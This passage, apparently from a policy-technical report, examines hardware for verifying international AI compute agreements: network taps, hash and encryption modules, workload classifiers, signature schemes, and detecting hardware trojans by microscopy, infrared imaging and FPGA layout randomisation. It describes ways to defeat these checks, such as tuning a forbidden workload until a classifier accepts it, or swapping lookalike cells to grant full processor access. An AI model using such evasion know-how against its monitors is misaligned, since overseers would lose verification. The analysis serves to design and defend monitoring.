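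This usually takes a digital signal processor, a specialised chip far more complex than the hash circuit behind it. Cankaya gives this as one reason a jointly trusted chip would not be enough. The processor sits in the tap's transceiver, which converts between light and electrical signals, and securing its supply chain takes years even when only one state has to trust it. Copper cables are no easier to tap, since a tap on the newest ones may have to recover a signal with only about 1/30,000 of its original power.

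Even a flawless hash circuit will hash whatever bits the receiver passes to it. A trojan in the receiver could replace a forbidden packet with an innocent one whenever it detected a trigger pattern. The host, by contrast, worries that the transmitter could leak data through slight changes in the brightness or timing of the outgoing light.

Slower links would avoid much of this. A 10 Gb/s optical link normally uses two brightness levels and needs no such processor. Cankaya calculates that a group of 256 Nvidia H100-class chips serving a language model produces about 385,000 tokens a second. Each token is sent in about 250 bytes, nearly all of it formatting, so the group sends about 0.77 Gb/s. One simple SHA3-256 circuit could keep up with that. States could therefore put a slow module on each group of chips instead of a few fast ones at the edge of the building. A data center with 100,000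 chips would need about 400 modules, which would give guards more places to watch.

The estimate covers only text sent to customers. Cankaya had no data on the other traffic on these links, and allows for up to a hundred times more traffic. Slow links also can't carry the traffic between chips that are training a model together. The same group of 256 chips can exchange about 205 terabits a second with other groups, and Cankaya proposes recording only random samples of that traffic.

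### Encrypting, recomputing and judging

Encryption lets a module control which chips work together. If a chip encrypts all the data it sends and only approved chips receive the key, no others can join the training run. The usual cipher, AES-GCM, handles each block of data separately, so many copies of the circuit can work on one message at once. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encryption takes about 75 operations per byte. Encrypting an H100's connection to the wider network would use the equivalent of 0.5 percent of the chip's computing power, and encrypting its much faster links to neighbouring chips would use about 3 percent. Network cards with dedicated circuits already encrypt up to 800 Gb/s.

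The cipher suits fixed-function logic, but managing the keys is harder. In Petrie and Aarne's procedure, the host declares which chips will communicate. Each module then looks up its partners' public keys, generates a random session key and sends it to them encrypted. This requires a random number generator, a secret key for each module and logic to manage the exchange. The host can check a hash by repeating the calculation on its own copy of the data and comparing every bit, but it can't easily check an encrypted stream, which looks random to anyone without the key. If the host had the key, it could let other chips into the group.

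Recomputation makes flexHEG complex. A Blackwell chip has 208 billion transistors, so the 1/192 share that Petrie and Aarne would like comes to about 1.1 billion, or 250,000 times as many as in a 6502. They add that less computing power could be workable, and a simple sampling calculation supports this. Multiplying two matrices with 10,000 rows and columns takes about 2 trillion operations, but checking one number in the answer takes only about 20,000. If 1 percent of the numbers are false, 300 random checks have a 1 − 0.99^300, or 95 percent, chance of finding at least one. Those checks take about 6 million operations, a tiny fraction of the original work.

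Finding out what to check is harder than checking it. The module has to identify the operation the host claims to have run, fetch its inputs from the AI chip's memory and allow for small rounding differences. Petrie and Aarne expect each chip to generate about 10 kilobytes of such claims a second, or a gigabyte a second for 100,000 chips. They estimate that developing a language to describe the operations and a system to check them would take about 20 person-years. A new generation of AI chips may add operations or number formats that a fixed circuit can't reproduce. Random checks also show only that the declared operations were correct, so a host could run extra, undeclared work between them and still pass.

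No small module can judge what a workload is for. Ansari reports that software classifiers identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy from measurements such as power use and network traffic. The tests were in cooperative settings, and nobody had systematically tested the classifiers against a host that disguises its work. Petrie and Aarne point out that a determined host could keep adjusting a forbidden workload until the classifier accepts it. Keeping the classifier secret would make this harder, but two states that inspect the whole module both know how it classifies. The openness that makes a counter or hash circuit more trustworthy therefore makes a classifier easier to fool. Petrie and Aarne also consider having a language model read the logs inside the secure hardware, but the module would then need something close to its own AI chip.

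States can sometimes replace the judgment with a physical limit, such as a slow cable, which has no logic to inspect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests giving a group of chips fast connections to each other but a very slow one to the outside, enough for answering questions but not for training together with other groups. Chips training a trillion-parameter model across several groups would normally exchange about 2 terabytes of corrections at every step. Over a 10 Gb/s link, each exchange would take 27 minutes, so a run of 100,000 steps would spend five years on these exchanges.

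The limit is less effective against training methods that rarely exchange data, and it does not restrict training inside one group. Cankaya warns that a single rack of Nvidia's planned 576-chip system could train a model that would have counted as frontier in early 2026.

### Fixed or updatable logic

A module that can only count operations could not enforce a later decision by the states to restrict a particular training method, so flexHEG has updatable software. Petrie and Aarne propose that the module accept new software only when k out of n named parties have signed it. The module computes a hash of the new software, checks each signature against its list of authorised signers, counts each signer once and installs the software if the count reaches k. Minor changes might need fewer signatures than major ones. The module could also require regular licences that specify a minimum software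 version, to stop a host from ignoring updates.

Allowing updates solves one problem for two rivals but creates others. Each will want a veto, so every update will need both signatures. A state that benefits from a flaw can then refuse to sign the repair. Each update also changes what the module does, so the states have to inspect the new software as carefully as the original device. Petrie and Aarne consider building in a minimum set of permissions that no later update could remove, which would reassure a host that fears a shutdown. But if that permanent part had a security flaw, nobody could repair it without the host's cooperation.

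With fixed logic, the states can inspect a design once and know that it will stay the same. The design can still have a few adjustable numbers, such as the limit on a counter, because inspectors can work out in advance what any permitted setting would do. Other proposals put the rules elsewhere. In Cankaya's system, the taps only record, and separate programmable machines check the records, including old ones when better software appears. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) likewise combines narrow-purpose hardware in data centers with a separate facility for the difficult computations. In *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, the device on the network only records commitments to encrypted traffic.

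States can also replace a fixed module that no longer meets their needs. Cankaya estimates that taps on all outside traffic of a 200,000-chip data center would cost $885,000, compared with about $9.3 billion for the data center itself. But manufacturing, inspecting and installing a new set would take much longer than a software update, which matters most when the change is urgent.

### Choosing a signature scheme

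A broken signature scheme would be such a reason. The compact circuit in Petrie's licence check uses ECDSA, a widely used scheme that a large enough quantum computer could break. Anyone with such a computer could forge licences for every module. The obvious replacement is ML-DSA, a US standard designed to resist quantum computers. Its security depends on certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, being hard to solve.

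Petrie cautioned in 2025 that quantum-resistant schemes were still under review. But Petrie and Aarne would like flexHEG's updates to use one, partly because AI could speed up the development of quantum computers.

A state that installed thousands of modules with the ML-DSA signature scheme in fixed logic would have to plan for the possibility that someone breaks the scheme. An updatable module could receive a new scheme as software, but it checks a signature before accepting an update, so an attacker who can forge signatures in the old scheme can also forge an update. The states would have to switch before the old scheme failed, or protect updates with a scheme that they expect to outlast the others.

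Petrie proposes mixing schemes so that an attacker has to defeat several. Some of his circuits would use no cryptography. The factory would store 10,000 secret random bits in such a circuit, which would choose 50 of them at random for each licence to contain. After five years of roughly monthly licences, an eavesdropper would know at most half of the bits and would have to guess about 25 for a new licence. With a one-second delay per attempt, that would take about a year. The drawback for rivals is that the module now contains a secret, which someone has to install and which a good enough microscope might read.

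A module that already hashes traffic could also use SLH-DSA, a signature scheme that NIST has standardised as a backup to ML-DSA and whose security depends only on a hash function. Its signatures are large, from about 8 to 50 kilobytes, and checking one takes thousands of hash computations. With some extra control logic, the simple SHA-3 circuit in the throughput example could check one in around a millisecond. Some modules could avoid the choice entirely. If inspectors read a counter in person, or both states record a tap's hashes directly from a guarded cable, a signature is only a second safeguard, and its failure would not by itself let anyone falsify the record.

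## Does an older manufacturing process make a chip easier to inspect?

A counter or a hash circuit may have few enough parts for inspectors to account for, but they still have to see those parts. The argument from simplicity also assumes that inspectors can see all of them if the factory uses an older process. Experiments support this only in part. In one large test, inspectors found every planted change in chips from three older processes but missed some in chips from the newest. Later research showed that certain changes are invisible on older processes too, and that designers can rule them out with almost no overhead. Keeping the circuit small and choosing its building blocks carefully may therefore help inspectors more than using an older process.

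### From a finished batch to a list of differences

Inspectors first choose chips at random from a finished batch, so the factory can't know in advance which ones must be free of tampering. They then take these chips apart, which destroys them. A chip's transistors lie in the silicon at the bottom, under layers of metal wiring connected by small vertical metal plugs called vias. In the full procedure, a technician strips off one layer at a time and images each with a scanning electron microscope, which sweeps a beam of electrons over the surface to show details far too small to see with visible light.

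According to *ZTEE*, a study of chip supply chains by the blockchain research group Flashbots, an advanced microscope of this kind can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Baker and colleagues say a modern chip can have up to 100 layers, and suggest saving time by stripping several copies to different depths at once. Chips made with an older process normally have far fewer layers.

Puschner, Kison and colleagues (2023), in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, used a shorter procedure. They milled and etched away the silicon from the back of the chip until they reached the lowest layer, and imaged only that layer. The image shows the standard cells, which are ready-made layouts for gates and memory elements that engineers combine into a circuit. Each type of cell has its own pattern of vias, which serves as a rough fingerprint. The image does not show the wiring in the layers above, so a chip with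 the right cells but altered wiring could pass inspection.

The microscope produces thousands of small images, and software stitches them into one. Because the images are taken from the back of the chip, the software has to flip them before it can lay them over the agreed layout. It also corrects stitching errors that leave the combined image slightly trapezoidal. It can then cut out each cell and check the layout for what should be there. Inspectors need the layout because comparing the chips only with each other would miss a trojan that is in all of them.

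The software looks for vias in the positions of filler cells, which designers use to fill the gaps in a circuit. Filler cells have no logic and no vias, so vias there suggest that someone has added a working cell. The software compares every other cell with a reference image of the same cell type and flags any that look different. A person then examines the flagged cells.

Chips made with an older process need far fewer microscope images per square millimetre, but the saving per cell is much smaller. Suppose inspectors want ten pixels across the smallest feature. At 90 nm each pixel covers 9 nm, so a square millimetre of chip takes about 740 images of 4,096 by 4,096 pixels. At 28 nm each pixel covers 2.8 nm, and the same area takes about 7,600 images. The newer process also fits more cells into that area. The chips that Puschner and colleagues examined had about 217,000 cells per square millimetre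 at 90 nm and 1.5 million at 28 nm, so the number of images per cell would be only about half again as high at 28 nm.

This calculation assumes that a process's smallest feature is the size in its name. This is roughly true for these processes but not for the newest ones. On a 2 nm process, for example, neighbouring gates are about 45 nm apart, according to Flashbots.

### Planted changes on four processes

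Puschner and his colleagues split into a red team and a blue team. The red team made ten changes at random positions in each chip's layout file, rather than in the chip itself, so that a genuine chip would look as if the factory had changed it. The blue team then tried to find the changes. In each file, four changes imitated an added cell and six imitated the replacement of one cell by another. The 40 changes affected about 0.001 percent of the 3.4 million cells.

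| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells on the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area imaged (mm²) | 2.089 | 1.848 | 1.052 | 0.962 |
| Hours of imaging | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |
| Hours of imaging per 100,000 cells | 7.5 | 4.0 | 5.8 | 2.5 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| False alarms for added cells | 0 | 0 | 4 | 17 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
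| False alarms for replaced cells | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes. All three misses were replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. The software raised 517 false alarms, few enough for people to check by hand. Dust or debris caused many of them. Running the detection software took another two to five hours per chip.

Imaging the 28 nm chip took more than twice as long per square millimetre as imaging the 90 nm chip, but only a third as long per cell. The team probably accepted poorer images at 28 nm, since Dorschel and colleagues later reanalysed the images and found much more noise and weaker contrast in them than in the 90 nm images. Slower scanning might therefore have caught more changes, but it would have reduced the time saved per cell.

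The perfect scores on the older processes come from few trials. Finding all six replaced cells on a chip still allows a true miss rate of up to 39 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Pooling the three older chips gives 18 out of 18 and lowers that limit to 15 percent. Older processes also didn't consistently produce fewer false alarms, since the 90 nm chip had far more than the 65 nm chip. The red team chose its changes at random, whereas a real attacker would look for the ones that are hardest to see.

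### Cells that look alike

In innovations-report's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, team member Steffen Becker hoped that machine learning would find the changes the team had missed. Three years later, Dorschel and colleagues, including Becker, found them with a simpler method. They recorded the position of every via, combined up to 50 examples of each cell type into a clean reference pattern, and checked whether any other type fitted a cell better than the one named in the layout.

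This method caught all six replaced cells on every chip. It raised 30 false alarms at 90 nm, 16 at 40 nm and 91 at 28 nm. At 65 nm it raised more than 5,000, because bright spots in those images looked like vias. The original method did well on the same images, so the researchers recommend using both. Extracting the vias took a laptop one hour for the 90 nm chip and 20 hours for the 28 nm chip. Checking the reference patterns took a person two to four hours for each process, and nobody has to repeat that work for another chip built from the same cells.

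The researchers then considered which cells a knowledgeable attacker would swap. They compared every pair of cells that had the same width but different functions, and scored each pair by the share of vias in matching positions. A score of 1 means the via patterns are identical. The average score was between 0.35 and 0.37 on the three older processes and 0.5 at 28 nm. Five pairs scored 1 at 28 nm, compared with one each at 90 nm and 40 nm. No pair scored 1 at 65 nm, but two scored 0.97.

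Most of the lookalikes were logical opposites. An XOR gate outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, and an XNOR gate outputs 1 when they match. Swapping one for the other reverses the result without moving a wire. Dorschel and colleagues made such swaps in the layout of a small open-source processor. Two swaps at 28 nm, or three at 65 nm, gave every program the highest level of access to the processor. They did not manufacture the altered chips, but the earlier study's images of the same cells showed that inspectors would not have seen the difference.

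Sharper images of the same layer would not distinguish two cells whose vias are in exactly the same places. Moving to an older process would remove only some of these pairs. Leaving the lookalike cells out of the design is a better remedy. The researchers rebuilt their 28 nm processor without the nine lookalike cell types, which increased its area by 0.013 percent and its power use by 0.022 percent. A factory could still insert one of the excluded cells, but it would no longer look like any cell that belonged there.

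Two states that design a governance module together could adopt this rule from the start and choose a factory whose cells are easy to tell apart. The study covered only one cell library per process, so it can't separate the effect of age from the designer's habits. Dorschel and colleagues predict that cells will be even harder to distinguish below 28 nm, because tighter packing forces them into more regular patterns, but the team had no images from such a process.

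### How many chips to destroy

If a factory alters the masks for a chip, every chip made from them will be altered, so thoroughly inspecting one chip could reveal the change. Random sampling is for when only some chips are altered, either because the factory used a second set of masks or because someone swapped chips later.

Suppose a share p of the modules is altered and inspectors always recognise an altered one. The chance that n randomly chosen modules are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives

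p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If 300 modules turn out to be clean, the inspectors can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of the whole batch is altered. The size of the batch hardly matters, as long as the sample is a small part of it.

Such a sample is practical because a module is small. The SHA-3 core in the throughput example has roughly 200,000 transistors, or 50,000 gates at four transistors each. At the imaging speeds in the Puschner study, one core would take a little under four hours at 90 nm and just over one hour at 28 nm. Imaging a sample of 300 on a single microscope would take 47 days at 90 nm or 15 days at 28 nm, not counting preparation. FlexHEG's recomputation processor, with 1.1 billion transistors, would take about nine months per chip even at the faster 28 nm rate. The size of the circuit therefore affects inspection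 time far more than the process does.

Missed changes weaken the result. If inspectors recognise an altered module with probability d, the limit becomes 3/(nd). With d at one half, as for the replaced cells in the original 28 nm test, inspectors who find no changes in 300 modules can conclude only that fewer than 2 percent are altered. The formula assumes that misses are independent, as they would be if they came from dust or a blurred image. But when an attacker swaps two lookalike cells, inspectors miss the change in every copy, so d is zero and a larger sample doesn't help.

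Sampling is also unlikely to catch tampering limited to a few modules. If five modules out of 100,000 are altered, a sample of 300 has a 1.5 percent chance of including at least one. To have a 95 percent chance, inspectors would need to destroy about 45 percent of the batch.

Whether this matters depends on what the altered modules do. If a host disables the counters on 1 percent of 100,000 AI chips, it has 1,000 unmonitored chips. At 10^15 operations a second each, they would together need more than three years to reach the 10^26 operations in the example agreement. The inspector can probably accept that. The host can tolerate less tampering when the risk is a leak, because a single module with a hidden transmitter in the right place could reveal the host's secrets. Network taps on the main connection to a data center are in such a place, and there are only a few of these taps.

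Flashbots suggests assigning chips at random, first to inspectors and then to buyers, so that a factory can't direct an altered chip to a particular customer. States could also assign chips at random to positions inside a data center. To catch inspectors who don't do the work, Flashbots would add some deliberately faulty chips to the sample and commit beforehand to which ones they are.

The inspection destroys the chip, so a false accusation that it contained a trojan is hard to disprove. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a forum post on this problem, did not reach a solution. Two states could at least inspect the chips together, with both watching each chip from selection to imaging. If a trojan came from the masks, they could confirm it on another chip made with the same masks.

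### Seeing through the silicon

Inspectors could examine every module if their method left the chip intact. Huang (2023) developed a cheap method that does this, IRIS (Infra-Red, In Situ), which works because silicon is transparent to infrared light. An inspector shines light with a wavelength of about 1,050 nm through the back of a chip and photographs the reflection from the lowest metal layers with a slightly modified digital camera. According to *Infra-Red, In Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, a post on Huang's blog bunniestudios, this works even on a chip already built into a product, but it shows only details about a micrometre across or larger.

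At this resolution an inspector can see where there is circuitry, but not what it does. Flashbots estimates that a trigger that waits for one particular 64-bit value needs more than 100 gates. At the average density of the chips in the Puschner study, 100 cells would fill a square about 21 micrometres wide at 90 nm, but only 8 micrometres wide at 28 nm. Extra circuitry of this size might be visible in an area that should be empty, and an older process makes it easier to spot. The inspector would still be unable to see that one cell had been swapped for another.

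Huang therefore combines IRIS with self-tests, which use circuitry inside the chip to check that its gates behave as designed. A trojan could fake the test results, but only with additional circuitry, which the infrared image is supposed to rule out. Nobody has yet proved how small such a trojan could be. The test circuitry also gives outsiders more access to the chip's internal state, which could help someone trying to extract a secret.

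IRIS needs a clear view of the back of the chip, which a governance module's sealed enclosure or protective coating would block. If the states inspect the module before sealing it, they have to watch it continuously until it is sealed. They could leave a window instead, but they would then have to protect the module against intrusion from that side.

X-ray ptychography produces much more detailed images. An X-ray beam scans the chip in overlapping spots, and a detector records how the chip scatters the rays at each spot. A computer reconstructs the structure from these overlapping measurements, and views from several angles give a three-dimensional picture that includes the wiring. The best images require a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces very intense X-rays. Flashbots considers the method far too expensive for checking chips in large numbers.

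| Method | What it shows | Can the module still be used? | Main equipment | Most suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy | Individual cells, and the wiring if inspectors strip every layer | No | Microscope and etching laboratory | Random samples |
| IRIS | Blocks of circuitry and empty areas | Yes | Modified digital camera | Every module |
| X-ray ptychography | Cells and wiring in three dimensions | In principle | Particle accelerator | A few critical modules |

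The expense might be acceptable for a few network taps if a whole agreement depends on them. The United States and China both have synchrotrons, so each could image the same module, but both would have to guard it whenever it travelled. For 100,000 modules, each beside an AI chip, it is more realistic to examine a sample with a microscope and take infrared images of the rest.

### Changes that images may not show

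Factories add small amounts of other elements to silicon to control how it conducts, a step known as doping. A change in doping can alter a transistor without changing its outline. The 2015 paper *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* says an electron microscope could reveal such a change in theory, but that this would be extremely difficult in practice, especially in large designs. It cites an estimate that good images of the contact layer, just above the transistors, cost 16 times as much as images of a metal layer. Dorschel and colleagues agree that special imaging can reveal these changes, but expect uniform images of an entire chip to be expensive. Inspectors would have much less to image if the circuit covered only a fraction of a square millimetre.

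An analogue trojan relies on gradual electrical effects instead of ordinary logic, so logic tests are unlikely to expose it. Baker and colleagues cite evidence that stripping and imaging selected parts of a chip can reveal these trojans. As a preventive measure, *T-TER* (2019) proposes routing the wiring so that tampering with it leaves visible evidence.

An attacker might also leave the chip untouched and add something to its package. According to Flashbots, as many as ten companies may handle a chip during packaging, testing and delivery. Inspectors can look for such additions by cutting through a sample of finished packages, which Ansari lists as one way to detect tampering by a state.

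If the factory writes the signing key into a module, it can keep a copy and later forge the module's reports. Copying the key leaves no physical trace, so even a perfect microscope image would not reveal it. Flashbots proposes having the chip generate its own key from electrical noise, ideally after inspection, so that nobody in the supply chain has seen it.

Electrical measurements are a separate way to check a chip, because extra circuitry changes its power use and timing. According to the 2015 paper, the smallest trojans they can detect are 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the whole design. That would be 4 to 40 transistors in Petrie's licence circuit, which has 40,000, but a trojan of 100,000 transistors could escape notice in a processor with 1.1 billion. This is a strong argument for a small circuit, whichever manufacturing process is used.

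Each of these checks leaves gaps, so Ilhan and colleagues recommend layers of defence, with the strictest for the most critical chips. A governance module would belong in that group, and the extra work would be practical because the module is simple and few would be made. They also suggest having neutral bodies carry out the checks and finding ways to share factory data without revealing trade secrets. Without a neutral body that both rivals accept, each would have to repeat the checks itself.

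Dorschel and colleagues give an order for adding such layers. A chip designer would start with secure transfer of the layout file, strict access controls and a record of every change, then exclude lookalike cells and run electrical tests. Inspecting samples under a microscope comes next and is much more expensive, and imaging the doping is for designs that justify the additional cost. These layers work best when they fail for different reasons. For example, swapped lookalike cells in a rarely used part of a circuit might pass both the electrical tests and microscope inspection, but excluding lookalike cells would defeat that attack.

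Ansari suggests that a realistic aim against a state with its own chip laboratories is to ensure that tampering leaves evidence inspectors can find later, rather than to make tampering impossible. The International Atomic Energy Agency works in a similar way. Under this standard, a state that alters its modules would risk exposure every time inspectors draw another sample.

### Who could make the chips

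Many more countries can also make chips with an older process. Only a few companies can make leading-edge chips, but SMIC, China's largest foundry, and factories in the United States produce chips in volume at 28 nm and above, so neither country would have to depend on the other, or on Taiwan, for its modules.

Older processes also make it easier to publish the chip's layout. A foundry gives its customers a design kit with the layouts of its standard cells, usually under a confidentiality agreement that also covers any chip layout that uses those cells. Some foundries have published the kits for their old processes. The most advanced open kit that Flashbots found was for a 130 nm process at the American company SkyWater. Without an open kit, the states would need permission to give both sets of inspectors the full layout.

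If each state made modules to the same logical design, each would have a supply that it trusted more than the other's. It would still have to inspect the modules it received from the other side. The two factories would also use different cells, so inspectors would have two layouts to check. Having two factories is more useful if the states run the same calculation on a chip from each and compare the answers. Baker and colleagues mention this as a way to detect a trojan when the suppliers have not coordinated their attacks. Neither chip has to be perfect, because the comparison provides part of the assurance.

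In split manufacturing, one foundry makes a chip's transistors and lowest wiring, and another adds the remaining layers. Perez and Pagliarini (2020) report in *A Survey on Split Manufacturing* that test chips had almost no faults and lost about 5 percent in performance. The first foundry doesn't see the upper wiring, which is supposed to make it harder to find a good place for a trojan. But design software tends to put connected cells close together, so the foundry can guess many of the missing connections. Some studies in the survey recovered nearly all of them, while others had little success.

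The method is a poor fit for two rivals. It protects a chip by hiding part of the design, but both states are supposed to know a governance module's full design. Perez and Pagliarini conclude that the security benefit disappears if the attacker at the foundry has the full list of gates and connections. The two foundries also need compatible processes and precisely aligned layers, which would require close cooperation between the states' chip industries.

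### The cost in speed, power and size

Flashbots estimates that making the same chip at 130 nm instead of 28 nm can raise its cost about twentyfold and worsen its power use or speed by a factor of five to ten. The extra manufacturing cost hardly matters for a small module such as a 50,000-gate hash core, which would cover only about half a square millimetre at 130 nm.

Speed is a more serious constraint. If each hash circuit runs at a fifth of the speed, a module needs five times as many of them to keep up with the same link, and inspectors have to image every copy. The signal processors in receivers for the fastest optical links also need a much newer process, so a module built on an older one is better suited to slower links.

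FlexHEG's recomputation processor would be too large to make as a single 90 nm chip. At the density of the 90 nm chip in the Puschner study, its 1.1 billion transistors would cover about 1,270 square millimetres, while a standard lithography machine can print a chip of at most about 860. The designers could divide it among several chips, but they would have to secure the connections between them.

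An older process that makes trojans easier to find may also make keys easier to steal. Flashbots points out that dense chips are much harder to probe for secrets, and a host with physical access to the module and a well-equipped laboratory could exploit the larger features of an older chip. A module that signs its own reports therefore relies more on its sealed enclosure if it uses an older process. A counter that inspectors read in person, or a tap whose hashes both states record directly, has no key to steal and can use the older process with less risk.

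## Do FPGAs remove the need to trust the factory?

A factory that makes an ASIC receives the whole circuit in advance, so it can study the design and pick the best place for a trojan. With an FPGA, the factory makes a blank chip, and the states load their circuit later. This makes a targeted trojan much harder, but it doesn't remove the need to trust the factory. Some parts of an FPGA do the same job whatever circuit the states load, so the factory could design a working trojan for those parts without knowing the circuit. FPGAs also create a new risk, because anyone who can reload the chip can replace the circuit.

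### How a blank chip becomes a circuit

An FPGA is a grid of logic blocks connected by wires and programmable switches. Each block contains look-up tables, which store an output for every combination of inputs. A table with two inputs has four memory cells, one each for the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11. The table acts as an AND gate if the cells hold 0001, and as an XOR gate if they hold 0110. Other memory cells control which blocks the switches connect. The configuration file, or bitstream, holds the values for all these cells. In the most widely used type of FPGA, the cells lose their contents when the power goes off, so the chip reloads the file from a separate memory chip every time it starts.

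When the factory makes an FPGA, nobody has yet decided which blocks will carry the sensitive logic. An attacker there can only alter some blocks and hope that the circuit ends up using them, so Trimberger calls such an attack probabilistic in *Trusted Design in FPGAs* (2007). He worked for the FPGA maker Xilinx, which had an interest in this argument.

Petrie and Aarne give three reasons for using FPGAs in flexHEG's Guarantee Processor. The states can publish the configuration for anyone to audit. The chip's uniform structure might make physical irregularities easier to spot. And the states can swap between configurations that do the same job with different layouts, so a trojan designed for one layout won't work on the others.

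### Moving the circuit around

Suppose a factory has altered one of 1,000 blocks, each equally likely to be the altered one, and the critical function uses ten of them. The function then has a 1 percent chance of using the altered block. Even then, the trojan needs a signal it can usefully change or leak. If it only corrupts a hash, for example, an honest host's records will stop matching and someone will investigate.

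A trojan in the masks is at the same position on every chip, so how many devices it affects depends on whether they share a layout. If they do, there is a 1 percent chance that the trojan affects all of them and a 99 percent chance that it affects none. If each of n devices has its own random layout, the chance that it affects at least one is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Devices | Average number affected | At least one affected, shared layout | At least one affected, separate layouts |
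|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 1 | 1% | 63% |
| 300 | 3 | 1% | 95% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 1% | Almost 100% |

The inspector would prefer separate layouts. A trojan that stops the counters would then affect about 1,000 of 100,000 AI chips, which the inspector can tolerate more easily than a 1 percent chance of losing every counter. A host worried about leaks would prefer one shared layout, which gives a 99 percent chance of no leak at all. The conflict is milder for network taps because there are so few. With separate layouts for five taps, there is a 5 percent chance that at least one is affected.

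Regularly changing a device's layout increases the chance that the altered block will be used, as adding more devices does. With a new layout every month, one device has an 11 percent chance of using the block at some point in a year, although each exposure lasts only a month.

An attacker can improve the odds by altering more blocks. Mal-Sarkar, Karam and colleagues (2016) raise this objection to Trimberger's argument in *Design and Validation for FPGA Trust under Hardware Trojan Attacks*. In the example, ten altered blocks would give a 9.6 percent chance of affecting one device, and a hundred would give 65 percent. Huang, who developed the infrared inspection method, replies in bunnie studios' *Can We Build Trustable Hardware?* that a broadly effective attack would make the chip noticeably larger, which X-rays could reveal without damaging it. This reply is more convincing for large trojans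 than for small ones because, as Mal-Sarkar and colleagues point out, FPGA circuitry is packed loosely enough to leave room for a few extra transistors.

Running two copies of the critical function in different places is a stronger defence. A comparator checks that they agree, and the device withholds its output if they don't. With ten altered blocks, the chance that both copies use at least one is about 0.8 percent, and to escape detection the two trojans would also have to cause the same error at the same moment. Mal-Sarkar and colleagues recommend building the copies differently, because identical copies could trigger identical trojans at the same time. In their design, a third copy switches on only after a disagreement, to show which of the other two is wrong, and this uses less power than running all three constantly. However, the comparator becomes an attractive target, and comparing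 outputs won't reveal a trojan that leaks data without changing the outputs.

Huang notes that a layout can be randomized just by adding a random number, or seed, to the source code, which makes the design software place the logic differently. Two rivals would have to choose the seed jointly, since a state that picked it alone could try thousands until one placed the sensitive logic on its own trojan. Each state could choose a secret number and give the other its hash. After exchanging hashes, they would reveal the numbers and combine them into the seed. They should reveal the numbers only after the chips have left the factory.

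### What inspectors would find in the blank chip

An FPGA contains far more transistors than the circuit it implements. The 200,000-transistor SHA-3 core fills about 5,500 look-up tables. Larger FPGAs commonly use six-input tables, and each table needs 64 memory cells. At six transistors per cell, that is 384 transistors per table, or 2.1 million for the hash core, not counting the switches and wiring.

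The chip also contains the unused blocks. Twelve of these cores fill about 13 percent of the mid-range FPGA that Cankaya priced for network taps, so the whole chip has around 500,000 lookup tables. The memory cells in those tables alone would contain nearly 200 million transistors, about a thousand times as many as the fixed hash circuit. At the 28 nm imaging speed in the Puschner study, one microscope would need about seven weeks per chip to image just these cells.

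An FPGA's uniform structure makes images of the chip easier to interpret, because inspectors can learn what one block looks like and search for any that differ. But the maker of a commercial FPGA usually keeps its layout secret, so inspectors could miss a change that the factory made to every block. Mal-Sarkar and colleagues doubt that imaging is practical for modern FPGAs, because the stack of metal layers hides the logic and the features keep getting smaller. They add that regularity helps an attacker, who can quickly recognise the repeated blocks and find the special-purpose circuits between them.

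Electrical tests can't cover everything either. A six-input lookup table has 2^64 possible settings, and a trojan might activate only when several tables have a particular combination of settings. Mal-Sarkar and colleagues suggest loading many random test circuits into small groups of neighbouring blocks, then into larger groups. An attacker can't prepare for tests that nobody has chosen yet, but this method is best at finding trojans that have only a few trigger inputs, located close together.

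Trimberger answers that the cost of a thorough inspection can be spread across many users, because the same blank chip can serve any number of designs. He also argues that a factory can't tell which chips will go to sensitive customers, so it would have to alter all of them, giving thousands of ordinary users a chance to notice. States could use this by buying FPGAs at random on the open market. However, ordinary users are unlikely to notice a trojan that waits for a rare trigger, and a factory that learned of a large government order could treat those chips differently.

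### Circuits that stay in the same place

Moving the logic doesn't move the circuit that loads the configuration, the clock managers that set the chip's timing, or the input and output blocks next to its pins. Mal-Sarkar and colleagues show that trojans in such parts can work without knowing anything about the user's design. For example, a trojan in a clock manager could wait a set time and then speed up the clock until the logic makes mistakes.

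For a governance module, the input and output blocks are a particular concern because all the data pass through them. A trojan there could leak data or alter a measurement before it reaches the audited logic. Two copies of the logic would then produce the same wrong answer, because both would receive the same false input.

The loading circuit has even more control, because it writes the configuration that determines what the FPGA does. Trimberger accepts that the states would have to verify this circuit and the related security functions completely, but he considers this manageable because they cover a very small fraction of the chip. Mal-Sarkar and colleagues object that even exhaustive tests might miss a trojan that copies a secret key and leaves everything else working normally. Their objection applies less to a module that holds no keys. But a trojan in the loading circuit could also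 change the configuration as it loads, so the states would still have to inspect that part of the silicon.

### Reading the configuration

The configuration is much easier to check than silicon. Inspectors can examine the exact file a module will use, as often as they like, without destroying anything. Trimberger describes a method in which software reconstructs the list of gates and connections from the finished configuration and compares it with the original design. This reveals both added and missing logic, so it can catch a design tool that secretly inserts a trojan. *Approaches for FPGA Design Assurance* (2021) extracts properties of the circuit from both the trusted source code and the finished configuration, and checks that they match.

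Two rivals couldn't rely on the FPGA maker's own software for this comparison, because a corrupt tool could insert a trojan and then hide it. They would need independent tools that can read the configuration format, which makers usually keep secret. In 2007 Trimberger knew of no report that anyone had decoded one. By 2019 the Prjxray project was documenting the format of Xilinx's 7-Series FPGAs, and SymbiFlow was building open design software for them.

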